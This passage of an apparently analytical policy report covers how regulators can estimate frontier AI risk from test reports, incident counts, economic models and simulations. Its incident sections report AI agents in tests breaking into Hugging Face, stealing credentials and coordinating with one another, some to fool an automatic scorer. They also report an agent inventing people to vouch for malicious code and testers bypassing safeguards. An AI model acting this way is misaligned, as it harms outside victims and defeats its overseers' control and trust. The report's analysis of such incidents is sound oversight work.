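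Newer models would probably help more, but with some problems more than others. In 2025 the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, a kind of mistake that better models make less often. Other problems were practical. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People may get better at using AI even if the models stay the same.

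The UK government gave a more alarming account of similar research two months before the trial appeared. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. This need not contradict Hong and colleagues, because people who succeed with AI may do so no more often than similar people using a search engine. In the 2025 trial, 55% of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. Without that group for comparison, an observer might have credited AI with every success in the group that used it.

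A government that wanted current evidence would have to repeat such trials regularly. It could learn more from each one by choosing tasks that a fair share of novices can finish and by recording their progress through every stage, since an expensive trial provides little evidence if nearly everyone fails.

### From ability to harm, and from harm to a rule

Even a perfect measurement of what people can do with a model would not establish how much harm would result. The simulated network Zero Energy had automated protection, but no human or AI security team responded to the attack, and some standard Windows protections were off. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security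 team. But the Centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would first have to get past. According to the UK government's announcement, AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Tests without safeguards are right for judging what a thief could do with a stolen model, but a regulator needs results with the safeguards on to judge the product on sale.

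Models also tend to do worse at real work than in tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that real research tasks are messier, and that models handle much shorter ones than benchmarks suggest. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat a time horizon as a measure of usefulness at work. The gap is less reassuring about crime, because an attacker can look for victims against whom the model works, whereas an employee has to do the task at hand.

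The last step is to estimate the rule's effect, which depends mainly on what attackers would use instead. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that models with openly downloadable weights are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and he expected some to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. If so, keeping one closed model off the market would delay attackers' access to those abilities by perhaps half a year. The delay could still be valuable if companies used it to fix their systems, but no test of the model can show whether they would.

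Testers can provide some evidence about a rule requiring a specific safeguard by running the same attacks with and without the safeguard. Anthropic's test of its new classifier for Fable 5 is an example. A regulator would also want to know what happened when the testers were free to change their technique.

### What a test report should contain

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. A regulator should therefore not rely on a score unless the report includes at least the following:

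- The harm in question and who would cause it. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, names two dangers, which are the automation of AI research and models that spread by themselves outside human control.
- The exact version of the model. Claude Mythos Preview went from 3 to 6 successes in 10 without changing its name.
- The prompts, tools, harness and budget, and whether the safeguards were on.
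- Every run, including interrupted ones, and the results under each reasonable way of scoring any cheating.
- An interval for each estimate and, if the test found no effect, the smallest effect it could reliably have detected.
- How many tasks the model failed. If it failed almost none, the report should give its ability as a minimum.
- Known faults in the test and any signs that the model recognised it.
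- Results for older models and for people without AI, so that readers can see what the new model adds.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check the testers' interpretation. AISI concluded from one evaluation that models had acted beyond their authorised scope. After it released some of the prompts, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that the models had not broken any explicit prohibition, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The distinction matters to a regulator because a model that ignores a clear ban needs a different remedy from one that interprets a vague instruction too broadly.

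The report should also disclose who paid for the test, what access the testers had and who could stop them from publishing. METR does this unusually well. It states that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

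Finally, a test report needs an expiry date. Haigh advised organisations in December 2026 to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A regulator could sensibly let reports lapse by default after a few months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. The developer would then have to repeat the test instead of relying on the old score.

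## Inferring risk from a few incidents

A test report describes what a model did under conditions the testers chose. An incident is an unplanned event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. In July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) had targeted real companies and people during tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

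One incident proves that a failure is possible. A good investigation can also establish how it happened, including what the agents were trying to do, which barriers failed and who noticed. But estimating how often such failures happen requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which the same thing could have gone wrong.

Suppose a regulator hears that an agent has escaped from a test environment, and wants to know whether this happens once in 10,000 runs or once in a million. If the developer did 50,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be 99% at the higher rate and only 5% at the lower rate, so the escape is strong evidence for the higher rate. If the developer did ten million runs, at least one escape would be almost certain at either rate, so hearing of one would not help the regulator choose between them.

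### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

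Hugging Face was the first to notice that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described the attack, which it had reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. It did not know which model the system used and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one. Anyone who recorded the incident that week would probably have classified it as a crime committed with AI.

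OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, after an alert about the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both reports attribute most of the activity to the internal research model and much of the behaviour to impossible tasks. They also describe agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made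 up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR used data supplied by OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in Redwood's summary that the group did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The best independent evidence is that the credentials OpenAI found match those Hugging Face had replaced, because Hugging Face had investigated the attack before it knew who was responsible.

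The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. According to METR, the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

METR's explanation is probably the better supported of the two, since METR examined the reasoning of about 1,300 agents. But there was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They noticed no lies in its work, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

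#### What stayed in the company's hands

OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact any non-public information. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They could not query the internal research model, which OpenAI had blocked access to. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Broadband Breakfast that outsiders still did not know how deep that last part of the attack had gone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents, although METR describes the instructions in general terms.

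METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure is unusually candid, and a regulator should allow for the same pressure when other investigators do not mention it.

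METR had earlier said that a full inquiry should, among other things, trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

The share of agents that took part is also unknown. About 700 joined the attack, but METR could describe the total only as tens of thousands because OpenAI redacted the details. The share would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and under 1% if there were 80,000. Even the exact share would be misleading, because the agents recruited one another, which makes the breach closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones.

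### Ten runs out of 122

For its incident, AISI published the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July, with 19 such actions in all. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

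Ten in 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works reasonably well with small counts, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. It contains every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, when the standard error is worked out from *p* itself:

|0.082 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 122)

The average hides large differences between models. AISI reports how many runs Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had, and that only one run with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong, so subtraction gives the rest:

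| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall share of 8.2% doesn't describe any particular model, because it depends on how often AISI ran each one. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the share would have been higher without any model behaving differently.

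All these intervals are also too narrow, because they assume that each run is independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent. If this dependence made the 122 runs equivalent to 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3.6% to 18%.

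#### Why this is not a deployment rate

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable without going out of bounds, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Almost none of these conditions are present when an ordinary customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. The 8.2% is an estimate for hard hacking tasks in AISI's setup, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

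After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is the company's own result for its own models, so it can't be used to convert AISI's 8.2% into a deployment rate. Even a very low rate could matter for a popular product. At one failure per million sessions, a service with ten million sessions a day would have about ten failures a day.

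For some rules, though, the rate without safeguards is the one that matters. Developers and government testers regularly run new models without the filters that customers get, so a rule about how they contain models during testing should be based on evidence from tests run without those filters.

Researchers can get better estimates by recreating an incident under controlled conditions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face breach, in which an agent with an impossible task decides to ask other agents for help, and compared it with control conditions. Forbidding messages did not reliably stop the agents, so the paper advises test builders to remove shared services. The study could not rebuild the later steps of the breach, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up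 to its own incident, tested eight models with a simulated internet. Simulation allows many runs without endangering anyone, but a model may behave differently if it realises that the internet is fake.

### What a clean record can show

If a developer runs a model 300 times and nothing goes wrong, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that value is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The upper bound after 300 runs without a failure is therefore about 1%.

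The rule gives 6.8% for the 44 clean runs in AISI's exercise. The table's 8.0% is higher mostly because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. Either way, 44 clean runs are too few to show that those five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one bad run in 35. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer would need about 30,000 clean runs.

The result is weaker still if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs came in 30 batches of ten, and runs in the same batch shared a prompt, a network and perhaps a message board. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in a batch. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every run in a batch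 always had the same outcome, there would be only 30 independent trials and the bound would be about 10%.

A clean record also depends on somebody noticing failures. If monitoring catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 apparently clean runs support a rate below 2% rather than 1%. Monitoring has had gaps in practice. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI caught its own incident through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the exercise as it ran.

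Finally, clean runs are evidence about the model version that produced them and may not hold for a later one. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its internal research model and found that the model probed its surroundings for unauthorised routes more often as training went on. Clean runs from early in training could therefore have given false reassurance about the finished model. If a developer has 3,000 clean runs of an old model and 100 of its replacement, the safest upper bound on the replacement's incident rate is the 3% supported by its own runs. To count the older runs as well, the developer needs an argument that the update did not affect the behaviour in question.

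### Counting incidents

A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable, since the one with the best monitoring may appear the most dangerous. Changes in monitoring also distort trends. After its incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Anything it finds will increase the number of known incidents, but the increase would not show that agents have become worse.

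Anthropic's July disclosure came from a search of this kind. *AI Safety* describes three incidents in which agents believed they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) puts Anthropic's review at 141,006 runs. That is one incident per 47,000 runs, which isn't comparable with AISI's rate of one run in 12. Anthropic counted incidents, each of which may include several runs, and the runs it reviewed include every one that might have had internet access, a much broader group than AISI's attempts at one difficult exercise.

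Companies can also disclose incidents late. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests dated back to April. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May, but the company did not disclose this until 5 August, more than three weeks after the breach. A regulator who checked the public record in June would have found neither. Public incident counts for the latest few months are therefore almost always too low, and a recent decline may only mean that companies have not yet reported their incidents.

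Press coverage produces the opposite error by making one incident look like several. The Hugging Face breach led to a disclosure from the victim, several from OpenAI, a conference talk, two long investigations and many news stories. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database group press reports by incident, but someone has to recognise that the reports describe the same event. AISI's August report named neither the software project that its agent attacked nor the member of the public who warned the maintainer. A later SC Media story named both, so a careless compiler could easily log the story as a second attack. The number of articles also depends more on how newsworthy an incident is than on how dangerous it is.

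Even with no duplicates, the total depends on the unit counted. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. OpenAI's report also describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May and intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has no evidence linking the May activity to the July attack, and it says the intrusions did not contribute to the breach. One analyst could reasonably count all this as one incident and another as three. A database should therefore record the unit it uses and link related events. It should also record the dates of occurrence, detection and disclosure separately, and let editors correct the recorded cause, as they would have had to do for Hugging Face within a week.

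### Near misses

Serious accidents are rare, so regulators in other industries also study near misses, in which something went wrong but did not cause a disaster. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That crew's airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

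The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 partly in response. Pilots and controllers report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. NASA warns users that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. The reports are valuable because they reveal ways an accident could happen that nobody had considered.

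Nuclear regulators also estimate how close each event came to an accident. To judge an event by its danger rather than by how alarming it sounds, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates the probability that, given the equipment failures that occurred, the remaining defences would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. It classes events with a probability of at least one in a million as precursors, and those above one in a thousand as significant.

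Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several precursors to the breach. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

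In hindsight, the case for acting on such warnings seems strong here, because stopping a test for a week or two would have been a small loss for OpenAI compared with the breach. To judge whether the June alert justified stopping at the time, a regulator would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and only OpenAI has that number.

Critics can also object that near misses lead to overreaction. After a vivid incident, regulators may write a rule against that failure and neglect a more likely one. A near miss is also partly evidence that defences worked, as in AISI's case, where a suspicious stranger and a careful maintainer stopped the attack. If companies expect every report to bring new restrictions, they will report less. Near misses can also create false confidence. Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles landed safely with damaged booster seals, and managers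 concluded that the damage was tolerable.

AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That judgment is reasonable, but nobody can yet calculate the margin the way nuclear engineers can with decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail. For AI, researchers would have to measure how often a maintainer approves disguised code or a monitor misses an attack, and experiments could supply some of those numbers.

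Until then, regulators can match their response to how much harm a mistake would do. A near miss can justify immediately pausing the test, improving monitoring and warning other developers, because a false alarm would lose only days of work. The same near miss would be much weaker support for banning a type of model. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face breach "a major warning shot" and fears it may be the last. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex technologies produce accidents as a matter of course. He argues that countries and companies should prepare to absorb repeated AI failures, which would be worthwhile even if this breach was a fluke.

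## Economic models, laboratory markets and simulations

Incidents can show how an AI system fails, but not how companies would respond to a rule that nobody has adopted yet. Without records of how firms reacted to similar rules, a regulator has to estimate their response by other means, such as economic models, laboratory markets or simulations. In an economic model, economists assume what firms want and work out what they would do. In a laboratory market, experimenters pay people to trade under the proposed rule. In an agent-based model, many simulated actors follow programmed decision rules, and market outcomes emerge from their interaction.

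### A safety floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how the common proposal to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models could make products less safe.

Their model has a developer, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine. The developer brings the product's safety up to a level *a*, and the specialist then raises it to *b*. In their simplest numerical example, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for safer products, and revenue equals *b*. If the two firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

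Developer: *b*/2 − *a*²

Specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, the specialist and the developer each add 0.25 to the product's safety, because beyond that point more safety costs each firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is therefore 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the market already delivers. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must meet the requirement on its own if the developer does nothing. The specialist then spends 0.2401 of its 0.245 revenue on safety, but stays in the market because a small profit is better than leaving. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

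The fall is tiny in this example, but other floors do more damage. With an equal split, the same formulas give:

| Floor on specialist | Floor on developer | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | None | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
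| 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor on the specialist below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one above 0.50 increases it. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the 0.49 floor. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, but final safety is still 0.49.

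With strict floors on both firms, as in the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Each firm benefits from the other's spending on safety, but neither can trust the other to spend more than is in its own interest. The floors remove that problem, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model there is always some weak floor on the specialist that backfires, as long as the firms share the revenue. But the proof depends on customers paying for safety. If they didn't, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, and a floor could not make things worse. The specialist must also be able to make up for what the developer leaves out. A medical software company can filter a chatbot's answers, but it can do little about a model that hides its abilities during tests. The economic model also excludes harm to anyone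 other than the customer, which is the main concern with frontier AI.

A regulator could not place its own proposal in the table without knowing how safe products already are and what more safety would cost. However, the fifth row suggests a precaution that needs less information. Requiring the developer to continue its current safety work prevents the loss, and a regulator can learn what that work is by asking for records.

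### When one number reverses the result

In some economic models, the recommended policy depends on a single cost. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, work out which policies would benefit consumers when two companies build competing products, such as legal assistants, on the same provider's AI model. Both companies pay to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

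In the model, policies that strengthen price competition, such as making prices easier to compare, reduce what consumers pay. They also lower quality, because companies earn less from each sale and so have less reason to spend money on fine-tuning. Consumers gain overall only if computing or preparing the data is expensive. Subsidies for computing, which Beijing and several other Chinese cities offer, benefit consumers only if those costs are low. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as stopping companies from exaggerating what their products can do, always benefit consumers, though they reduce the companies' profits and raise the provider's.

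Computing costs are falling, so Qian and colleagues conclude that a policy on price competition may stop working while a subsidy starts to work. A government could not use this result to choose a policy today, because nobody has measured the cost at which computing counts as "expensive" in a real market. It could use the result to decide which costs to measure, and has a reason to review the policy as those costs fall. The model leaves out safety, so the result does not apply to it.

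Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), examine how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be dangerous. In their model, people do not know whether a disaster will happen, and they grow more confident that it won't as time passes without one. If it does happen, the damage is greater the more productive the technology has become, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back.

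Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because the damage would be greater if it proved dangerous. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A uniform tax on its use would help but would generally not be enough, since the technology is more dangerous in some industries than in others.

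The case for waiting to regulate depends on how much people learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a one in five chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. If a dangerous technology has only a one in fifty chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 18% after five years, so people have learned very little by waiting. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to frontier AI.

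#### How long a compute control lasts

Export controls on chips raise a similar question about time. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes ten times as much compute as a restricted country can put into one training run. If the country's compute doubles every year and better algorithms halve the amount needed every year, the gap shrinks fourfold a year. The control then delays the country by

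log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

If better algorithms instead cut the compute needed to a third every year, the delay is 1.3 years. The starting gap is also uncertain. The top of ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute is more than two and a half times the bottom, and that difference could change the delay by more than eight months under the first assumption.

A restriction on who may use a finished model works only until somebody else offers the same ability. The restricted country could have that ability after about five months, based on AISI's estimate of how far openly downloadable models lag, even if it needed 20 months to train such a model itself. The chip control would still limit how many copies of the downloaded model it could run. A forecast of how long controls will last therefore has to consider every way around them, including theft of a model's weights, because the fastest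 one determines how long they last.

### Paying people to trade under a proposed rule

In a laboratory market, the experimenter decides what the goods are worth. A buyer might learn privately that a unit is worth $5 to her. If she buys it for $3, the experimenter pays her the $2 difference. A seller who is told that the unit costs him $1 also keeps $2 from the sale. Researchers almost never know these values and costs in real markets. In the laboratory they know all of them, so they can easily calculate the largest gain the traders could have made and compare it with what the traders achieved under different rules.

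James Hong and Charles Plott used a laboratory market to study a proposed regulation in *Rate Filing Policies for Inland Water Transportation* (1982). US barge operators negotiated their rates privately, and the government was considering making them file their rates publicly in advance. Hong and Plott set up a market that resembled part of the barge industry. In some sessions people negotiated prices by telephone, and in others they had to post them. Posting led to higher prices, fewer trades and smaller total gains, and put the smaller participants at a disadvantage.

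That result is relevant to frontier AI because the terms of large compute contracts are mostly secret, and a regulator might want to make cloud companies publish their prices. The barge experiment is a good reason to test the idea first or to collect the prices confidentially, though it doesn't prove that publishing them would raise the price of compute.

Laboratory markets had a more direct influence on the sale of radio spectrum. After Congress authorised auctions in 1993, economists proposed that the FCC sell many licences at once in repeated rounds of bidding, because the value of a licence often depends on which others a company wins. Plott and others at the California Institute of Technology tested auction designs with paid participants and helped check the software. The first such auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten nationwide licences. Before another large auction in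 2008, the FCC used experiments to help choose a method for bidding on packages of licences.

These experiments were useful because the FCC would write and run the auction itself, so experimenters could reproduce the rules that real bidders would face. They were less able to reproduce the bidders' finances. In 1996, the FCC sold licences to smaller companies on credit, and the largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion and later went bankrupt. An experiment is unlikely to reveal that kind of problem when its participants receive cash from the experimenter and have no company to lose.

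No published experiment appears to have tested a proposed AI rule by having people trade compute or access to models for real money. The nearest equivalents are role-playing exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as governments and AI companies. These games can suggest strategies that designers had not considered. But players are not paid according to their decisions, and there are usually too few games to compare two rules statistically.

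A laboratory market would be useful to a government that wanted to auction time on a public supercomputer or distribute a limited number of permits for large training runs. It would be less informative about the thirty-day rule. Experimenters could pay participants to release products before their rivals, fine them for accidents, and see whether a compulsory wait makes them more or less careful. But the experimenters would have to choose the chance of an accident themselves, and that is one of the main things a regulator doesn't know.

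### A simulated market for hospital data

*Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares laws for the sale of patient data by Chinese hospitals to AI companies, a market with almost no public data. Zhang and Zhu, both at Peking University's law school, combined fieldwork, a survey of a language model and an agent-based model, and they call the result a "policy lab".

Zhang and Zhu began with fieldwork between 2022 and 2025. One of them worked for four months at the research institute of the Shanghai Data Exchange, advised two AI start-ups and interviewed more than 30 people in the industry. They found that completed sales of sensitive data were rare. Hospitals feared that they would be blamed if anything went wrong. Buyers could not judge the data before they had it, so they relied on the hospital's rank. Distance mattered too, because buyers had to win over department heads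 in person. Zhang and Zhu based the factors influencing their simulated buyers and sellers on these observations.

Zhang and Zhu surveyed a DeepSeek language model instead of people to find out how much each factor mattered. In one survey, they told it to act as the head of data procurement at an AI company and gave it 24 choices between two datasets, with the option of buying neither. The datasets differed in size, price, distance and the rank of the hospital. In the other survey, the model acted as the head of a hospital and accepted or refused 24 offers, which varied in price, amount of data, risk of harm and strictness of enforcement. They repeated the surveys with different descriptions of the company or hospital.

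From these answers they estimated the highest price a company would pay and the lowest price a hospital would accept. The hospital's lowest price is

(4.88 + 0.32 × data + 0.71 × risk + 2.98 × enforcement) / *α*

where risk and enforcement each run from 1 to 3, and *α* is the weight that a particular hospital places on money. One step up in enforcement therefore raises the price about four times as much as one step up in risk.

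The simulation divides mainland China into 14,526 hexagonal cells. Real data on the locations of AI companies and top hospitals determine how many buyers and sellers each cell contains. In every round, each company makes an offer to the hospital whose data it values most, and each hospital chooses its highest bidder. The two agree on a price between the company's maximum and the hospital's minimum, with the stronger party getting the better deal. The sale goes through if the company has enough money left. Enforcement tends to become stricter where there has been a lot of trade.

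Zhang and Zhu then changed the law and ran the simulation again. They measured welfare as the gains of buyers and sellers minus any harm to outsiders that neither of them pays for. When hospitals bear all the liability, welfare averages about 1.8 in the simulation's units. The other rules had these effects:

| Rule | Change in trades | Change in welfare | Standard error for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
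| Hospitals need patients' consent | −0.145 | −1.517 | 0.133 |
| Low-risk data is exempt from liability | +0.015 | +0.016 | 0.170 |
| Hospitals are immune from liability for harm | +0.078 | +0.103 | 0.225 |
| Buyers bear the full risk of harm | +0.021 | +0.305 | 0.150 |
| Buyers bear the risk of both harm and enforcement | +0.070 | +0.113 | 0.145 |

Zhang and Zhu conclude that welfare peaks when buyers are liable for harm, and they call this "rigorous evidence" for buyer liability. Their estimates are less decisive, because the welfare gain of 0.305 is significant only at the 10% level and is not clearly different from the gain when buyers also share enforcement. The two estimates for buyer liability come from straight lines fitted to results with different shares of liability. At a buyer's share of zero, both lines should give the welfare level under hospital liability, the ordinary rule.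 They give 1.92 and 1.99, but the direct comparison gave 1.79. Gaps of that size make the 0.305 gain less convincing.

More runs could settle the statistical question but would not make the conclusion much stronger, because the standard errors reflect only random variation between runs of the same program. Ten times as many runs would shrink them by about two thirds but would provide no new information about hospitals.

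### Why buyer liability raised welfare

Moving a cost from seller to buyer often changes only the price. Suppose a hospital wants at least 10 for a dataset, including 2 for the risk of harm, and a company will pay up to 12. Their joint gain from the sale is 2. If the law moves half of the risk to the company, the hospital will accept 9 and the company will pay up to 11, so the joint gain is still 2.

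Zhang and Zhu explain the increase by arguing that the company can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, because it controls the data after the sale. This is a respectable legal argument, but the simulation does not test it. The formulas for buyers subtract a share of the risk from what buyers are willing to pay and contain no term for spending on safeguards, so a simulated company that becomes liable does not protect the data any better.

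The gain must therefore come from something else in the program. Companies and hospitals may attach different costs to the same risk, so moving it to the party with the lower cost would raise measured welfare without making patients safer. Budgets could also contribute to the gain. Prices fall when companies bear more of the risk, but only the price is deducted from a company's budget, not the liability it takes on. Companies can then afford more data than they could if they had to set money aside for claims. Zhang and Zhu could test these explanations by giving both sides the same cost of risk, charging expected liability to the budget and adding a choice of safeguards. If buyer liability lost its advantage after the first two changes, the present result would be no reason to adopt it.

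The finding on patient consent also partly follows from how Zhang and Zhu set up the rule. In the simulation, the rule excludes hospitals without patient consent from the market, which reduces trade. The welfare measure assigns no value to patients' control over their records, so the result is no reason to reject the view that patients have a right to refuse.

### Can a language model answer for a hospital?

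Zhang and Zhu's main evidence for using language models as respondents is a replication study by Cui and colleagues. The study used three language models to repeat 156 published experiments in which people had read short scenarios and responded to them. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Effects also tended to be larger with the models than in the original experiments.

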